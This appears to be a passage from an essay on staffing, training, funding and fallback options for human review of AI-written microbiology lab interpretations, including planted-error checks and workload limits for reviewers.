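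Trained laboratory scientists could do much of the routine review and pass difficult cases to a specialist. UK biomedical scientists increasingly report results using agreed algorithms, and consultant clinical scientists do much the same work as consultant microbiologists. If scientists reviewed all 96 outputs in the example and passed one in five to a specialist, who spent ten minutes on each, the specialist's time would fall from 6.4 to 3.2 hours a day. The total time would rise to 9.6 hours.

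A scientist may not recognise a difficult case, so some cases should be escalated automatically, such as those involving a suspected carbapenemase or a species without a breakpoint. Where scientists or nurses replace doctors, the British Infection Association wants a written assessment of any gaps this leaves.

Services need reserve reviewers for outbreaks. A measles outbreak at a children's emergency department in Birmingham, for example, brought in 366 patients for testing and led to 161 confirmed cases and 2,397 exposures. The Healthcare Infection Society recommends joint appointments across organisations partly because they make it easier to move staff in a crisis. University microbiologists, recent retirees and staff at public health laboratories could also serve as reserve reviewers. They would need working logins and regular practice, perhaps a few test cases a month, so that they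 don't have to learn the system during an outbreak.

### Training and workload limits

A hospital can't train new microbiologists quickly, but it can teach the ones it has to review a model's work. The trial in Pakistan suggested that general teaching about AI is not enough. Planted errors can also serve as practice, especially if they include omissions and outdated breakpoints. A laboratory could require new reviewers to catch a set share of these errors before they work alone.

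Deciding what trainees should do is harder. If the model writes every first draft, the trainees who will be reviewers in ten years may never learn to interpret a result without one. One solution is to have trainees write their own interpretation of difficult cases before anyone opens the model's draft. This gives them practice and also provides the laboratory with an independent reading. Someone has to discuss the result with them, which also takes time. In England, the recommended allowance for supervising a trainee is a quarter of a programmed activity, or about an hour a week.

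US law offers a precedent for limiting a reviewer's workload. Under CLIA, nobody may screen more than 100 Pap test slides in 24 hours, and laboratories may not treat that maximum as a target. Anyone who screens 100 must take at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes a slide. In the staffing example, a reviewer who spends four minutes on each output could review 97 in 6.5 hours, which is close to the cytology limit. However, reviewing written comments is a different task from screening slides, and CLIA sets no such limit for microbiology reports.

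A laboratory could find its own limit on session length by planting errors throughout the day. If reviewers catch 60% of them in the morning and 40% in the late afternoon, shorter sessions would help more than another training course. A laboratory would need a few hundred planted errors to be reasonably sure of a difference that size, so several laboratories might need to combine their results.

### Who pays, and what the payment rewards

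Most laboratories would probably pay for review from their own budgets. A salaried reviewer has no financial reason to hurry or to approve a doubtful draft. But the laboratory bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to the ward, which saves money when hospital stays are shorter, and to the patient, who gains most from an avoided error. A manager can therefore cut review time to save money without seeing the resulting losses in the laboratory's accounts. To protect review time, the laboratory could set a minimum number of review hours in its budget and report the share of errors that reviewers catch to the hospital's safety committee.

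Fees for each interpretation bring in more money as the work grows, but they reward speed. A reviewer who earns $10 a report makes $60 an hour by spending ten minutes on each, $150 by spending four minutes, and $1,200 by spending 30 seconds, which is long enough to click "approve". Fees also give the laboratory a reason to request review of outputs it could safely release unreviewed.

The US insurance programme Medicare has billing codes for pathology consultations that could avoid some of this. Since 2022, the code used has depended on the complexity of the case or the time spent. The codes cover only written opinions that another clinician has requested and that require medical judgement, so a quick signature would not qualify. But they are designed for pathologists, which leaves out many doctoral microbiologists, and a doctor is unlikely to request a second look at a wrong comment that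 seems sensible.

Public health budgets are the natural source of funding for surveillance and outbreak review, because a check at one hospital protects patients at others. An agency that depends on accurate counts also has a reason to pay for careful work. But the money may not last. In the WHO survey, only 22% of countries reported that their national plans on drug resistance were both properly funded and fully implemented. If funding starts with an outbreak and stops soon after, experienced reviewers will leave between outbreaks. For similar reasons, the Healthcare Infection Society calls for permanent funding for preparedness and surveillance.

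A hospital could also include the cost of review in its software contract. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, selective review in the four-minute example costs $640 a day, or $1.60 for each of the 400 outputs. Full review costs $6.67 per output. The hospital would then know the system's full cost before buying it. This can also reward accuracy, because a vendor whose model needs less review could charge less.

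The vendor should not employ the reviewers, though, or pay them according to how many drafts they approve, because they would know that each rejection is evidence against the vendor's product. It would be safer for the hospital to collect the charge and hire the reviewers itself. For patients' reports, salaried reviewers paid partly from such a charge seem least likely to have their judgement distorted. Surveillance needs its own public funding, since no single hospital has much reason to pay for it.

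### Who gets the time that AI saves

AI may free far more time than review takes. Suppose microbiologists used to write all 400 daily comments themselves, at six minutes each. That took 40 hours a day, or about six people. If a model writes the comments and microbiologists review only a selection, at four minutes each, the work falls to 6.4 hours a day, which frees about five people.

A hospital that cut all five positions would have one reviewer left, but the outbreak in the example needs three. It would do better to keep at least two of the five on work that can wait during an outbreak, such as teaching, audits and testing new model versions. Cut positions are also hard to restore, because replacing a specialist takes years.

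In many laboratories the question will be less stark because some posts are already vacant. Graf and colleagues describe the use of AI to read slides and culture plates as a partial answer to microbiology's staffing shortages. If two of six posts are vacant, the first two posts' worth of time that AI saves only lets the remaining four staff keep up.

Professional bodies hope that AI will reduce specialists' workload without replacing them. ASCP's *AI, Staffing Pressures, and a Shifting Workforce* (2025) says that AI can complement laboratory professionals, and the Healthcare Infection Society expects it to free specialists' time. Both organisations represent people whose jobs are at stake, but the fear of job cuts is reasonable, because the society also reports that UK pathology has lost many specialised scientists to cost savings. A hospital can settle this before buying a system by stating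 in the business case how many of the saved hours will go to review.

### Where no expert can be reached

Hospitals with no microbiologist on site and no regional hub to call still have several options. The right one depends largely on what their laboratory can do and how good their connections are.

| Option | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A distant specialist reviews the riskiest reports | A phone or internet link that works most days | Replies may be slow |
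| Software or a model chooses from comments that specialists approved in advance | Reliable susceptibility tests | No help with unusual cases |
| A model writes advice, labelled as unreviewed | Reliable tests, and a doctor who can compare the advice with a guideline | Errors that nobody nearby can recognise |
| The doctor receives results and a local treatment guideline | Reliable tests and an up-to-date guideline | The doctor has to interpret the results alone |

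A remote specialist is probably the best choice wherever the connection allows it, and the workload may be smaller than it seems. A small hospital with 20 outputs a day might have four high-risk ones. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would take 40 minutes a day, so one full-time reviewer could cover nine such hospitals. Urgent measured results should still go to the doctor at once.

Approved comments are the next best option, because experts have already reviewed them. A comment can still be the wrong one for the patient, but it can't contain an invented breakpoint. If no comment fits the case, the report should give only the results and advice to contact a specialist if the patient can be transferred.

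The evidence is stronger for other kinds of decision software than for language models. Contagion's *Can AI Solve the Skills Shortage in Antimicrobial Stewardship?* (2025) describes two randomised trials, called INSPIRE, of software that advises doctors as they order antibiotics. The software cut the number of days on extended-spectrum antibiotics by 28.4% for pneumonia and 17.4% for urinary infections, with no significant difference in safety. But it did not interpret laboratory results. Software that predicts the risk of resistance also needs data on local patients and microbes, which a hospital without bacteriology doesn't have.

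Free-text advice from a model is the riskiest of the options. Gorenshtein and colleagues describe a test of GPT-4 on 44 real patients with bacteria in the blood. Its first choice of antibiotic was appropriate for 64% of them, and 16% of its plans were potentially harmful. In another test, on seven real patients, GPT-4o agreed with specialists on the antibiotic every time but was wrong about isolation precautions for five. Newer models would probably do better, and a hospital might reasonably use one if it has found that its doctors choose better with the advice.

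Until then, a safer use of the model is to generate questions for the doctor, such as whether to check the patient's kidney function, look for an allergy or take a second blood culture. A bad question wastes a few minutes, which is less harmful than a bad recommendation that can leave a patient on a drug that doesn't work.

Hospitals that use any of these options can still have their work checked later. Once a month, their laboratory could send a few stored isolates and the matching reports to a national or regional laboratory, which would repeat the tests and have a specialist read the comments. Twenty cases a month would give 240 a year, enough to reveal a common error.
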